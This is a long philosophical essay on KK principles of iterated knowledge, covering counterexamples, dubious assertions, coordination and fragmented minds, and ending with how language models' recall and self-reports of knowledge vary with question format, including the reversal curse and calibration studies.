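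Neither case specifies why Dudley holds his mistaken theory. If he has good evidence for it, he is like Justine, and the answer again depends on whether he could reason his way past the evidence. If he has no good reason for it, a defender can say that the knowledge is within his reach and only a prejudice keeps him from it. This seems right on an account of P that idealizes away such failings. An account that depends on Dudley's actual powers is less helpful, because nobody knows how he could discover that belief takes 70% confidence and not 90%, and people don't find out such things by thinking for ten minutes.

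### Reflection KK

An anonymous referee suggested to Goldstein and Hawthorne a principle that avoids the phrase "in a position to know":

*Reflection KK*: If a person knows *p*, and comes to believe that she knows *p* by competently reflecting on whether she does, then she knows that she knows *p*.

Reflection KK is modelled on the widely accepted principle that anyone who knows *p* and competently deduces *q* from it knows *q*. A two-year-old who never reflects on whether she knows where the cat is can't be a counterexample to Reflection KK. But Reflection KK also doesn't imply that there is anything she could find out.

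Goldstein and Hawthorne think Reflection KK may just restate positional KK. Their first objection to it uses the version of the Justine case in which she has strong evidence that she doesn't know *p*. If she reflected and concluded that she did know *p*, she would be going against her evidence. A defender can reply that this wouldn't be *competent* reflection, but the principle covers fewer people as the standard for competence rises.

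Goldstein and Hawthorne also argue that reflection is less robust than deduction. Fred sees a zebra and knows that it is one. He has read philosophers who deny that this puts him in a position to know that the animal isn't a cleverly disguised mule, and he agrees with them. On a whim, he deduces that it isn't a disguised mule anyway. They judge that Fred could come to know this despite his theory. But if Dudley, with his mistaken theory of belief, concludes on a whim that he knows he has hands, they judge that he doesn't know that he knows.

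These judgments seem right, and they differ because only Dudley's theory contradicts his conclusion. Fred's theory is about what he can know, while his conclusion is about the animal. Dudley's conclusion is about his own knowledge, and his theory implies that it is false. Someone who accepts Das and Salow's account of KNOW could still insist that Dudley reasoned from something he knew and could not have gone wrong by following that rule. But this reply would again rely heavily on safety in a case where the belief doesn't look like knowledge.

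It is still unclear what competent reflection is. Logic courses teach people what makes a deduction competent, but there is nothing similar for reflection. If competent reflection is just following KNOW, Justine and Dudley can both do it. If it is any reflection that produces knowledge, Reflection KK is true but trivial. A useful definition would have to fall between these two, and Goldstein and Hawthorne leave open what it might be.

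### How a defender of positional KK can reply

A defender of positional KK doesn't also have to defend doubly positional KK. If Justine and the ravens refute the stronger principle, she can accept that, because positional KK implies only that someone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. She can also adopt the liberal reading, which counts a knower as in that position if she could reason her way past misleading evidence. And if someone's doubts about whether she knows destroy her first-order knowledge, positional KK doesn't apply to her.

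This leaves people who keep their first-order knowledge but couldn't reason their way past the evidence, or the mistaken theory, that implies they lack it. The defender of KK should probably treat them as exceptions. Das and Salow's Restricted KK already allows exceptions, but only those that the closure principle for deduction needs, and Goldstein and Hawthorne give a reason to doubt that these are enough. Fred can't be justified in believing that the animal is a disguised mule while he knows that it is a zebra, because his reasons for thinking it is a zebra count against its being a mule. But a person's reasons for thinking that she has hands don't count in the same way against the claim that she doesn't know that she has hands. KK therefore has exceptions that closure for obvious consequences lacks, so its defender must also restrict it to people who have no good reason to think that they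 don't know and who hold no theory of knowledge that implies that they don't.

The restricted principle still applies to many cases. The woman who learned at school that Bamako is the capital of Mali has no theory of knowledge and no reason to distrust her memory, and the principle implies that she is in a position to know that she knows. Radford's student, if he knows any history, would be an exception.

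## Whether the weaker principles explain what the strong one explains

Part of the case for occurrent KK is that it would explain why certain remarks sound absurd and how people manage to act together. Goldstein and Hawthorne think the weaker principles avoid the counterexamples only by giving up these explanations. They conclude that anyone who wants something like KK should just accept KK.

### Dubious assertions

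"It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds like a contradiction, although it could easily be true. Timothy Williamson explains this with the *knowledge norm* of assertion, under which people should assert only what they know. Nobody can know both that it's raining and that she doesn't know it is, by the reasoning of Fitch's proof.

A *dubious assertion* goes one level higher: "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." This also sounds bad, but the knowledge norm doesn't explain why unless something like KK is true. Fawell sets out how occurrent KK fills the gap. Suppose that a speaker knows what she has asserted:

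1. K(*p* ∧ ¬KK*p*), by assumption.
2. K*p* ∧ K¬KK*p*, because anyone who knows a conjunction knows each half.
3. K*p* ∧ ¬KK*p*, because knowledge requires truth.
4. KK*p* ∧ ¬KK*p*, by occurrent KK.

The last line is a contradiction, so nobody can know a dubious assertion, and anyone who makes one breaks the norm.

San points out that this explanation doesn't need KK, only the weaker principle that nobody who knows *p* also knows that she lacks second-order knowledge of it (K*p* → ¬K¬KK*p*). The woman who has never asked herself whether she knows the capital of Mali is no counterexample, since she hasn't noticed that she lacks the second-order knowledge. Simon Goldstein defends an equivalent principle, which he calls Fragility. Fawell objects with the case of a man who wants to be famous for professing to know nothing. The man knows where his house is, but wishful thinking keeps him from believing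 that he knows. If he noticed this, he could apparently know that he lacks second-order knowledge and still know where his house is.

Showing that nobody can know a sentence also does not by itself explain why the sentence sounds bad. Fawell (2022) observes in *The Explanatory Power of KK* that nobody can know a falsehood either, yet reasonable false statements usually sound fine. For the explanation to work, the impossibility would have to be obvious to ordinary speakers, and KK is hardly obvious if philosophers have argued about it for decades.

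### Where the derivation breaks

Positional KK changes the last line to PK*p* ∧ ¬KK*p*, which means that the speaker is in a position to know that she knows, but doesn't know it. This isn't a contradiction, and positional KK was designed to allow for it. Doubly positional KK doesn't produce a contradiction either. If the speaker knows *p*, she is in a position to know it, and so in a position to know that she is in that position, but, as Goldstein and Hawthorne note, she may still not know that she knows.

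A defender could instead apply positional KK to the whole dubious statement. If the speaker knows it, she is in a position to know that she knows it. Fawell considers whether it follows that she is in a position to know "I know *p*, but I don't know that I know it", which nobody could know. He thinks this step needs an implausible closure principle for being in a position to know. The speaker might have misleading evidence that people can know a conjunction without knowing each half, and people aren't in a position to know everything that follows from what they are in a position to know. For example, Kurt Gödel was presumably not in a position to know at the age of twelve that arithmetic is incomplete.

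This problem seems avoidable. If people can always know what they are in a position to know, positional KK implies possibility KK, which rules out knowing a dubious statement by San's version of Fitch's proof. The proof assumes only that someone who knew that she knew the whole statement would also know that she knew its first half, so it doesn't need closure for P. But a defender who takes this route still has to answer San's argument about the tree. She can't answer it by saying that people are sometimes in a position to know what they couldn't possibly know, because her explanation of dubious assertions relies on the link between P and possible knowledge.

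Another repair starts from the fact that someone who makes a dubious assertion has presumably considered whether she knows. If considering a question always gave people the knowledge they were in a position to have, she would know that she knew, and the contradiction would return. Fawell replies that something can always go wrong between considering a question and knowing the answer. He borrows John Turri's example of Mr Lacy, who knows that the Spurs will play the Pistons and that they will win if they do. Lacy has all the evidence he needs to know that the Spurs will win, but he doesn't know it, because he reaches that conclusion by the rule "from any two premises, conclude anything whatsoever".

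### Explaining the oddity as a failure of reason

Das and Salow start from a slightly different remark: "It's raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that." They think it is incoherent even as a private thought. They also think Restricted KK, which covers only people able to apply the rule KNOW, is strong enough to explain why. The people it leaves out couldn't sensibly have this thought. Someone without the concept of knowledge can't think it at all, and someone who loses her confidence when the question comes up will no longer say that it's raining.

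They also compare the remark about rain with asserting something while taking no stance on an obvious consequence of it. Any restricted closure principle should still explain why such an assertion is odd. A restricted KK principle should then explain the oddness of the remark in the same way.

This is more promising than trying to show that nobody can know a dubious assertion. A speaker who takes no stance on whether she knows declines to draw a conclusion one short step away, which is a fault even if everything she has said is true. But this explanation works only if the step is as obvious as a simple deduction, and the cases of Justine and Dudley put that in doubt.

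An anonymous referee suggested a similar repair to Goldstein and Hawthorne. Suppose that, as a rule, people shouldn't say "I don't know whether *q*" if the question interests them and they are in a position to know *q*. A dubious assertion would then suggest that the speaker isn't in a position to know that she knows *p*. By positional KK, it would follow that she doesn't know *p*, although she has just asserted it. Goldstein and Hawthorne give three counterexamples to the rule:

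- A student in a maths exam can say that she doesn't know whether a claim is true, even if she could deduce it from what she knows.
- Someone looking at a red wall, in the grip of sceptical doubts, can say that she doesn't know whether she knows that it is red. Many defenders of positional KK would say that she is in a position to know that she does.
- Someone who, like Fred, has read doubts about closure can say that she doesn't know whether she knows that the zebra in front of her isn't a disguised mule.

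The exam case shows only that the rule should be limited to answers the speaker can easily reach. The other two cases are harder to dismiss, because the speaker is only a step or so away from the answer and has an understandable reason for not taking that step.

### Other norms of assertion

Willard-Kyle proposes that people should assert only what they are in a position to know. He has in mind what Jennifer Lackey calls selfless assertions. In one example, Sebastian is a paediatrician who has seen the overwhelming evidence that vaccines don't cause autism. His daughter was diagnosed with autism shortly after a vaccination, and in his grief he has stopped believing what the evidence shows. When a patient's parents ask, he tells them that there is no connection. It seems proper for him to assert this, though he doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

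Willard-Kyle's norm also accounts for the simpler remark about rain, because nobody is in a position to know what she couldn't know. But it can't restore the explanation of dubious assertions. Anyone who knows something is in a position to know it, so an assertion that satisfies the knowledge norm also satisfies Willard-Kyle's. If positional KK allows someone to know a dubious statement, both norms permit her to assert it.

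The new norm does help with a different explanation, Daniel Greco's. Suppose that people may assert whatever they know. If occurrent KK is true, anyone who may assert *p* may also assert "I know that *p*", so a speaker who retreats to "I don't know whether I know" is being needlessly reticent. This explanation fails with positional KK, because the speaker may not yet know that she knows. It works again if people may assert whatever they are in a position to know. But Willard-Kyle gives only a necessary condition for assertion, and the explanation needs a sufficient one. Fawell also objects that people often have good reason not to say things they are entitled to say.

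Fawell's own explanation doesn't use any version of KK. He proposes that people should assert something only if they *believe* that they know it. This fits the fact that "How do you know?" is usually a fair response to an assertion. He adds two norms for belief. Someone who believes that she knows two things together should believe that she knows each, and nobody should believe anything of the form "*q*, and I know that I don't know *q*". The explanation then goes as follows:

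1. A speaker asserts *p* ∧ ¬KK*p*.
2. She should therefore believe that she knows it.
3. She should then also believe that she knows each half: K*p* ∧ K¬KK*p*.
4. But this has the forbidden form, with K*p* in place of *q*.

Whatever she believes, she breaks one of the three norms. This seems a better explanation than positional KK's, since each norm is plausible whether or not KK is true. But the question Fawell raised about KK applies here too, because it isn't clear that ordinary speakers would notice a conflict that takes three norms to derive.

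It also conflicts with Lackey's verdict on Sebastian, who doesn't believe that he knows what he tells the parents. Fawell suggests that Sebastian's moral duty to the family may override the norm. Willard-Kyle has a case in which morality, if anything, counts against the assertion. Jimmy has good evidence that Santa doesn't exist but can't quite stop believing in him, and he tells his younger brother, "There is no Santa." Willard-Kyle thinks Jimmy has failed as a brother but not as a speaker. This verdict is less clear than Lackey's, since Jimmy presents himself as surer than he is.

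Matthew Benton has another explanation, that it is careless to assert something without knowing that one knows it. Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, gives a counterexample. A woman counts the audience in a lecture room and correctly gets 350. Her margin for error is 5, so she knows that there are at most 355 people, but she doesn't know that she knows this. A trustworthy oracle then tells her that she didn't miscount by between 1 and 5. She can now work out that there are exactly 350 people, and she has many levels of knowledge that there are at most 355. But the oracle would have told her the same thing if there had been more than 355, so asserting "There are at most 355 people here" is no safer than before. Salow thinks this helps KK by removing a rival explanation. The counterexample doesn't affect Fawell's norm, which requires only a belief.

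### Whether the oddity is about KK at all

Occurrent KK also rules out too much. *Iteration and Preservation*, an Oxford thesis, points out that it makes even "I don't know whether I know that *p*" impossible to know. If KK is true, anyone who lacks second-order knowledge also lacks first-order knowledge. Someone who knew that she was unsure whether she knew that *p* could therefore work out that she didn't know it, and would no longer be unsure.

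Yet people do say such things. The actor John Bradley thought he knew how *Game of Thrones* would end, until he read that its producers had said the actors only *think* they know. He then told an interviewer that he didn't know what he knew. Positional KK allows for this, because someone can know something without knowing that she knows it. But the referee's rule would bring the problem back. If Bradley's remark suggested that he wasn't in a position to know that he knew the ending, positional KK would imply that he didn't know it, which would settle the question he was unsure about.

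The thesis also compares dubious assertions with remarks that aren't about knowledge, such as "The wall is red, but there might be trick lighting." That remark sounds just as bad, even if the speaker can see that the wall is red and hasn't checked the lights. The thesis tentatively suggests that mentioning a possibility can raise the standard for what counts as known. If something like this is right, no version of KK is needed to explain dubious assertions, and positional KK loses little by failing to explain them.

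### The bomb-disposal team

The other main use of KK is to explain how people coordinate. In San's example, the members of a bomb-disposal team are at different locations, and each must enter the same code. Once one of them enters a code, the bomb will explode unless the others enter the correct one within a time limit. In one version, headquarters sends the code to everyone on an open channel. They all enter it, and the bomb doesn't explode. In the other, headquarters carelessly sends it to each member as a private message. Each assumes the message was meant for the whole team but reached only her, so nobody enters the code.

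Everyone knows the code in both versions. The usual explanation is that only the open message produces *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows the code, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Possibility KK helps to explain how common knowledge could arise. Suppose two members can tell that they are in the same situation, so that whatever one knows or could know about the code, the other also knows or could know. If the first knows the code, so does the second. By possibility KK, the second could know that she knows it. So the first could know that the second knows it. By similar reasoning, each further level is attainable. This reasoning doesn't apply to the private messages, because the members can't tell that their situations are alike.

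But attainable knowledge may not be enough for action. Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine two generals on opposite hilltops who will succeed only if they attack together, and who will attack only if they have common knowledge that they will. Under occurrent KK, the generals get the extra levels of knowledge automatically, whereas under a weaker principle they have to achieve each level separately. Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that any rule about how people accumulate beliefs would solve this problem. They think the obvious candidate, that people believe that they believe whatever they believe, would turn the weaker principle back into KK.

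The critics are clearly right about the first few levels. A team member who *could* work out that her colleagues have seen the code, but hasn't, has no reason to risk entering it. It is much less clear that she needs the hundredth. The private messages cause trouble at the second level, because each member thinks nobody else has the code. Real teams succeed without thinking about the hundredth level, and it may be enough that each member could settle any doubt that came up. If so, positional KK could explain the higher levels, but something else, such as the open channel and ordinary attention, would have to explain why the members actually have the lower ones.

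### San's warning

San argues that both explanations would also support KK's negative counterpart. "I'm not going to say whether it's raining, but for all I know, I know that it is" sounds odd too. Explaining this in the same way would require the principle that if someone doesn't know *p*, she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she doesn't know *p* (¬K*p* → ¬K¬K¬K*p*).

In a matching bomb case, the terminals only shut down for a while if everyone enters the same wrong code, but the bomb explodes if some members enter a code and others don't. Headquarters announces a code on the open channel and then retracts it because the source was unreliable. If the retraction is also public, everyone waits. If headquarters sends it to each member privately, each thinks that the others still trust the code, so they all enter it and the terminals shut down. To explain why everyone waits in the public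 case by common knowledge that nobody knows the code, we would need the principle that whoever doesn't know something could know that she doesn't. By San's collapse result, anyone who accepts both that principle and possibility KK must also accept the strong negative principle. So either the arguments for possibility KK fail, or they differ from the parallel arguments.

The negative principle for assertion is false. A woman who wrongly believes that Timbuktu is the capital of Mali doesn't know that it is. But she can notice that she doesn't believe she is ignorant about it, and so she can know that she doesn't know she is ignorant. The remark about rain must therefore sound odd for some other reason, and that reason might also explain dubious assertions.

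A simpler answer to the bomb cases is that, after the retraction, the team members can easily tell that they don't know the code. This explanation doesn't require that everyone who fails to know something could find out that they don't know it. But the explanation of the original case also needs only that these people, with this message in front of them, can know that they know the code. Successful coordination is therefore weak evidence for any general KK principle, including possibility KK.

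## Knowledge that is available under some questions and not others

Whether a person can tell that she knows something may depend on how she is asked. This happens with ordinary facts too. Most people know how they tie their shoes well enough to do it, but many can't immediately say whether they loop the lace around their right thumb. Some philosophers account for such cases by describing the mind as *fragmented*, meaning that a person can have a piece of information for one task and lack it for another.

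In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) introduce the idea with phone books. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contains the same listings as an ordinary one. But a hacker who had only a number could find the name at once in a reverse book, while in an ordinary one he might have to read hundreds of pages.

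### Access tables

Human memory can work the same way. In Elga and Rayo's main example, Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he says he knows this, but he can't produce the name.

Elga and Rayo describe Jack with an *access table*. It pairs each *elicitation condition*, a situation in which he has to answer or choose, with the information immediately available to him in that situation:

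| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

The man in Das and Salow's example who knows a friend's telephone number only when he dials it would have a similar table.

Elga and Rayo argue that no simpler description of Jack's state is adequate. If we say he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we seem to predict that he can answer both questions, and if we deny it, that he can answer neither. If we say instead that he acquires the belief only when he hears her name, we must still explain what it was about his earlier state that makes her name bring the fact back so easily when the apartment number doesn't, and any explanation will have to mention the conditions.

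Elga and Rayo use the same idea to explain why many people get stuck when asked whether any English word ends in "mt", although they have known for years that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it. Someone who hears the answer may well think "I knew that already." On Elga and Rayo's view, she is right, and she gains access to old information for a new purpose.

It is harder to say how finely to divide the conditions. A table with a row for every question anyone could ask Jack would list what he would do without explaining it. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to account for as much of his rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it, which leaves a lot to judgment.

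In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo can accept this, because they use their tables to specify what information a person has under which conditions and leave it to cognitive science to find the mechanism. Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic than Norby but still calls such models "a crude simplification".

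### The unconfident examinee

An access table can also describe Radford's student, who thinks he is only guessing when he answers questions about English history. In Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's retelling (*Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, 2010), the student, Jean, correctly dates Queen Elizabeth's death to 1603. He is surprised to learn that many of his answers are right, and concludes that he does know some English history.

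Jean's problem is the opposite of Jack's. Jack can tell that he knows his neighbour's name but can't produce it, while Jean can produce the date but can't tell that he knows it. Only Jean's case counts against KK. Elga and Rayo don't discuss him, but his table might look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jean |
|---|---|
| Someone asks when Queen Elizabeth died | She died in 1603 |
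| Someone asks whether he knows when she died | Nothing to suggest that he does |
| Someone tells him that his answers were right, then asks what he knows | He knows some English history |

The last row gives little support to positional KK. Jean needed new evidence to find out that he knew, and on the accounts that allow people to reason only from what they already have, he wasn't in a position to know that he knew before he got that evidence.

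Radford was arguing against the view that knowledge requires belief, and philosophers such as Keith Lehrer and David Armstrong replied that Jean's case isn't a clear example of knowledge without belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel put a modified version of the case to passers-by on a university campus. In it, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date to a friend a few hours earlier. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall the date, and writes "1603" as what she takes to be a guess. Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, but only 37% of another 30 said that she believed it.

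When people were asked whether Kate *thought* that the queen died in 1603, 77% said yes, and the gap nearly disappeared. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean something like "guess". That may be so, but it makes the survey weaker evidence that people can know things they don't believe.

For KK, the difference between Kate and Jean matters more. Kate remembers studying the date, and if someone asked her about it calmly in the corridor, she could probably tell that she knew it. Jean has forgotten his lessons, so a calmer question wouldn't help him.

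### Whether KK holds within each fragment

Daniel Greco (2015) has used fragmentation to defend KK. On his view, as Goldstein and Hawthorne describe it in *Iteration and Fragmentation*, people believe and know things relative to fragments, and different situations activate different fragments. Each fragment is consistent, contains everything that follows from what is in it, and satisfies KK.

Dudley, for example, says that he doesn't 100-know that he has hands. A defender of this view can say that Dudley believes this only relative to the fragment he uses in philosophy classes, and that he does 100-know that he has hands relative to the fragment that guides him through the rest of the day. The apparent counterexample to KK would then combine first-order knowledge from one fragment with a doubt from another. Greco's *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* gives a similar diagnosis of people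 who seem to be rationally unsure what their evidence supports. Greco thinks that they have the evidence for the purposes of some tasks but not others, and that philosophers who describe these cases often use "evidence" in two senses without noticing.

Goldstein and Hawthorne object that KK must still hold within the classroom fragment. They imagine Tim, who denies that he 100-knows any empirical truth. While arguing for this, he points to his hands as an example and says that he has them. So he seems to know, in the classroom, that he has hands. If KK holds there, he also 100-knows it there, which he denies. A defender of KK has to say that Tim's classroom fragment contains no empirical knowledge. If someone instead denies 100-knowing anything, the defender must say that this person's classroom fragment contains no knowledge of any kind.

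They make the same complaint about contextualists, who hold that the standard for counting as knowledge varies with the conversation. On that view, Tim's denial would have to create a context in which it is false to say that he knows any empirical truth.

This is a good objection to occurrent KK but not to positional KK, because Tim, like Dudley, can be in a position to know something he refuses to believe. A defender of positional KK doesn't need fragmentation to give this reply.

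Jean is a harder case for the fragmented version of KK. According to Elga and Rayo, people act sensibly given their desires and the information available to them at the time. If Jean had second-order knowledge in the fragment that produces "1603", he should be willing to bet on his answer, but presumably he isn't. A defender could say that betting is a different task that activates a different fragment. But if his mind is divided that finely, the fragment that contains the date does nothing except produce it, and nothing Jean says or does could show whether KK holds there.

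### The reversal curse

Some language models have a memory like Jack's. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on a fact in one direction often couldn't retrieve it in the other, and called this the *reversal curse*. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) illustrates it with the band Oasis. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), but not which famous band played its first gig there.

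People often use "models that learn 'A is B' fail to learn 'B is A'" as shorthand for the finding. But as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the names doesn't always produce a valid reversal. If Ann is Bob's mother, the reverse fact is that Bob is Ann's child, and a model that concluded Bob was Ann's mother would be wrong.

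Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found the reversal curse in controlled experiments. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey through Time". They showed the models many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but held back the reverse of some facts for testing. Models trained in the standard way, by predicting the next word, got close to 0% of the held-back reversals right.

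Accuracy was higher when training hid some of the words and made the model fill them in. For a model of the type behind most chatbots, it rose to 45% on the fictional celebrities and to 16.7% on facts about nonsense words. But accuracy fell back to 0% when the training never required the model to predict the name that came first in the original fact.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at the activations of the models that had improved. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple probe found no distinctive step from one to the other. This suggests that the models had stored the two separately, although the experiment can't rule out a more complicated connection.

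*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to the left-to-right order in which models learn and produce text. A failure to understand inverse relations doesn't seem to be the cause. When the training data contained both orders, models did almost equally well in both directions.

Commercial models do much better on real facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

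Web text presumably states many real facts in both orders, which would explain why GPT-5 scored 74% while models in the controlled experiments scored near zero. The multiple-choice results suggest that these models usually have the association in both directions but sometimes can't produce the name without help. Calderon and colleagues compare this with people who can't recall an answer but feel, often correctly, that they would recognize it.

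Calderon and colleagues say that a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply it in at least one of two tasks that recreate the fact's original Wikipedia context. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers all four of their questions about it correctly, two in each direction. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall 26–34% of them. So for roughly 30% of the facts, whether we say that the model has the knowledge depends on whether success under one condition is enough.

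They also found no significant difference between questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text and questions with more natural wording. An access table for these models could therefore put such rewordings in the same row, while keeping the two directions in separate rows. Older models would need more rows. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each person. Even for the most consistent model, the 2023 version of GPT-4, two randomly chosen answers about the same person agreed only about 70% of the time.

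### Second-order knowledge relative to a query format

"Do you know the capital of Mali?" is also a question, and the answer to it may vary with how someone asks it. A query format fixes the wording, the answer options and the steps allowed before answering. We can then define positional second-order knowledge relative to a format:

Suppose a subject knows *p*. She is in a position to know that she knows *p*, relative to a format, if she could come to know this by answering the question "Do you know?" in that format, without the format giving her any information about *p*.

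The last condition excludes questions that give the answer away, and most multiple-choice questions, which narrow it down.

The definition is in the spirit of Kearl and Willard-Kyle's account, and the format is the fact that the speaker holds fixed. Relative to a question in the last minute of an exam, Kate isn't in a position to know that she knows the date, but she probably is relative to a calm question in the corridor.

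Positional KK doesn't mention formats, so we need to remove the relativity to formats. One option is to say that *some format suffices*. David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar principle about first-order knowledge, on which a person knows whatever any one of her mental compartments knows. Elga and Rayo don't accept the corresponding principle for belief. One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard. The principle for belief implies that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't. Lewis's principle doesn't imply that she knows both, because they can't both be true.

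If some format suffices, positional KK is easy to satisfy. A counterexample would have to be someone who knows *p* but couldn't find out under any format that she knows it. Kate is therefore no longer a counterexample, but Jean still seems to be one if he knows the date.

A stricter option is to require success in every format, as Calderon and colleagues require a model to answer all their questions before they say it knows a fact. This standard makes positional KK false for nearly everyone, since Kate's panic would refute it, though it may be sensible for people who have to rely on a model. Anyone can also invent worse formats, such as demanding an answer within a tenth of a second, and defenders of the principle never meant that a knower could recognize her knowledge under those conditions.

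The remaining option is to make a *normal format* the standard, as McHugh does when he restricts his principle to normal conditions. This seems closest to what people mean by being in a position to know. A plain, unhurried question is a normal way to ask a person what she knows, and by that standard Kate passes and Jean fails.

It is hard to define a normal format without looking at who passes. If a normal format is just one in which knowers can tell that they know, positional KK is true by definition. For people, we can appeal to our long experience of asking one another questions. It is much less clear what to appeal to for a language model, because its developers' training choices affect which formats it handles well, and the next version may handle different ones.

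### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A model faces 100 questions and knows the answers to 70 of them. For each question, a researcher also asks whether the model knows the answer, using three formats:

- The *leading* format is "You know this one, don't you?" The model always says yes.
- The *plain* format is "Do you know the answer? Reply yes or no."
- The *reasoned* format asks the same thing but lets the model work through the question first.

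| Format | "Yes" on the 70 known answers | "Yes" on the 30 unknown answers | Right about itself, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Plain | 56 | 6 | 80 |
| Reasoned | 63 | 3 | 90 |

Suppose also that the model answers yes to 52 of the known questions in both the plain and the reasoned format, and that no question gets a mistaken yes in both. Assume for now that a correct yes shows that the model is in a position to know that it knows.

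If the model must succeed in every format, it passes on 52 of the 70 answers it knows. If the plain format is normal, it passes on 56, and if the reasoned format is normal, on 63. If success in any one format is enough, it passes on all 70, because the leading format always produces a yes. Positional KK would then be true of this model, but only trivially, since it would be equally true of a model that knew three answers and said yes to everything.

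The obvious repair is to count only formats that *discriminate*, meaning that the model answers yes more often when it knows the answer than when it doesn't. This excludes the leading format, where it answers yes 100% of the time either way. The plain and reasoned formats still count. In the plain format, the model answers yes 80% of the time when it knows the answer and 20% of the time when it doesn't. In the reasoned format, the rates are 90% and 10%.

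Without the leading format, the model passes in at least one format on 56 + 63 − 52 = 67 of the known answers. The other three are exceptions to positional KK. This count is still generous, since no single discriminating format gets more than 63. The plain and reasoned formats together also produce a mistaken yes on nine of the 30 unknown answers, more than either does alone, so a researcher who accepted a yes from either format would credit the model with nine pieces of knowledge it doesn't have.

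Discrimination isn't enough for second-order knowledge either. Positional KK concerns each piece of knowledge separately, but discrimination is a measure of how a format performs over many questions, so a model could discriminate well overall and still answer yes about Mali by luck.

The leading format resembles trying to follow KNOW, the rule "If *p*, believe that you know that *p*". Suppose the model believes an answer to each of the 100 questions, but 30 of those beliefs are false or true only by luck. If it tries to follow KNOW every time, it will conclude that it knows all 100 answers and will be wrong in those 30 cases, as in the leading format.

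The results differ if the model has no answer to some questions, say 20 of the 30. KNOW needs a premise, so a model trying to follow it now draws only 80 conclusions, 70 right and 10 wrong. The leading format still produces 30 mistakes. Trying to follow KNOW therefore filters out questions the model has no answer to, but it can't filter out those where the model's belief is mistaken.

Das and Salow would add that in the 70 good cases the model is actually *following* KNOW. A defender of the leading format might likewise say that the basis of each correct yes is "saying yes while knowing the answer", which also guarantees truth. But that basis doesn't help to explain why the yes is true, as Das and Salow's Explanatory Constraint requires, because the model would have said yes whatever it knew. When the model applies KNOW, its conclusion at least depends on its having an answer. Das and Salow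 and their critics disagree, in the case of Mr Magoo, about whether the conclusion also depends on the answer's being knowledge.

Jacomy and Borra think that real models behave rather like the one in the leading format, and write that language models always "assume" they "know". Their evidence bears on this only indirectly, since it comes from questions about birth dates, and the models date from 2023. But one result suggests a better format. GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time for people whose date came out the same under all 32 wordings of the question. A researcher could therefore have a model answer a question in many wordings and say that it knows only if its answers agree. At GPT-4's rates, the model would still be wrong about one time in eleven when it said it knew.

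## How language models' reports of what they know vary with the question

When a language model correctly answers yes to "Do you know the capital of Mali?", it may know that it knows the answer. But it may just be relying on something that tends to go with being right, such as how often Mali came up in its training text. Or it may be following a habit, since developers train chatbots to say "I don't know" to some kinds of question, and a model can learn to hedge on those without any information about what it knows.

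These explanations overlap. A woman in a quiz might think "African capitals, I learned those at school" and conclude that she knows the answer. She is relying on a cue, but her conclusion could still be knowledge if the cue is reliable enough. It is less likely to be knowledge if she would have concluded the same about a capital she had got wrong. The most informative experiments are therefore those in which the cue is present without the knowledge, or the reverse.

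### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models built by Anthropic. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved when the models saw a few worked examples first.

The models' accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question's format. Both fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Yet the same model was well calibrated when shown a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. Both formats require the model to judge an answer on its own merits, so the phrase "none of the above" seems to have caused the trouble, rather than a lack of knowledge.

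Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the answer, labelled "proposed answer", and asked it to choose between "True" and "False". *P(True)* is the probability the model assigned to "True". Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

Models got better at judging an answer when they were shown several of their own answers to the same question. For instance, before judging whether "James Monroe" was the third president of the United States, a model might see that its five attempts were James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. Judgments of short answers improved significantly, while judgments of long ones, such as computer programs, improved less. Everything in the list came from the model, so the list doesn't give the answer away, but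 it is evidence of which answers the model tends to produce.

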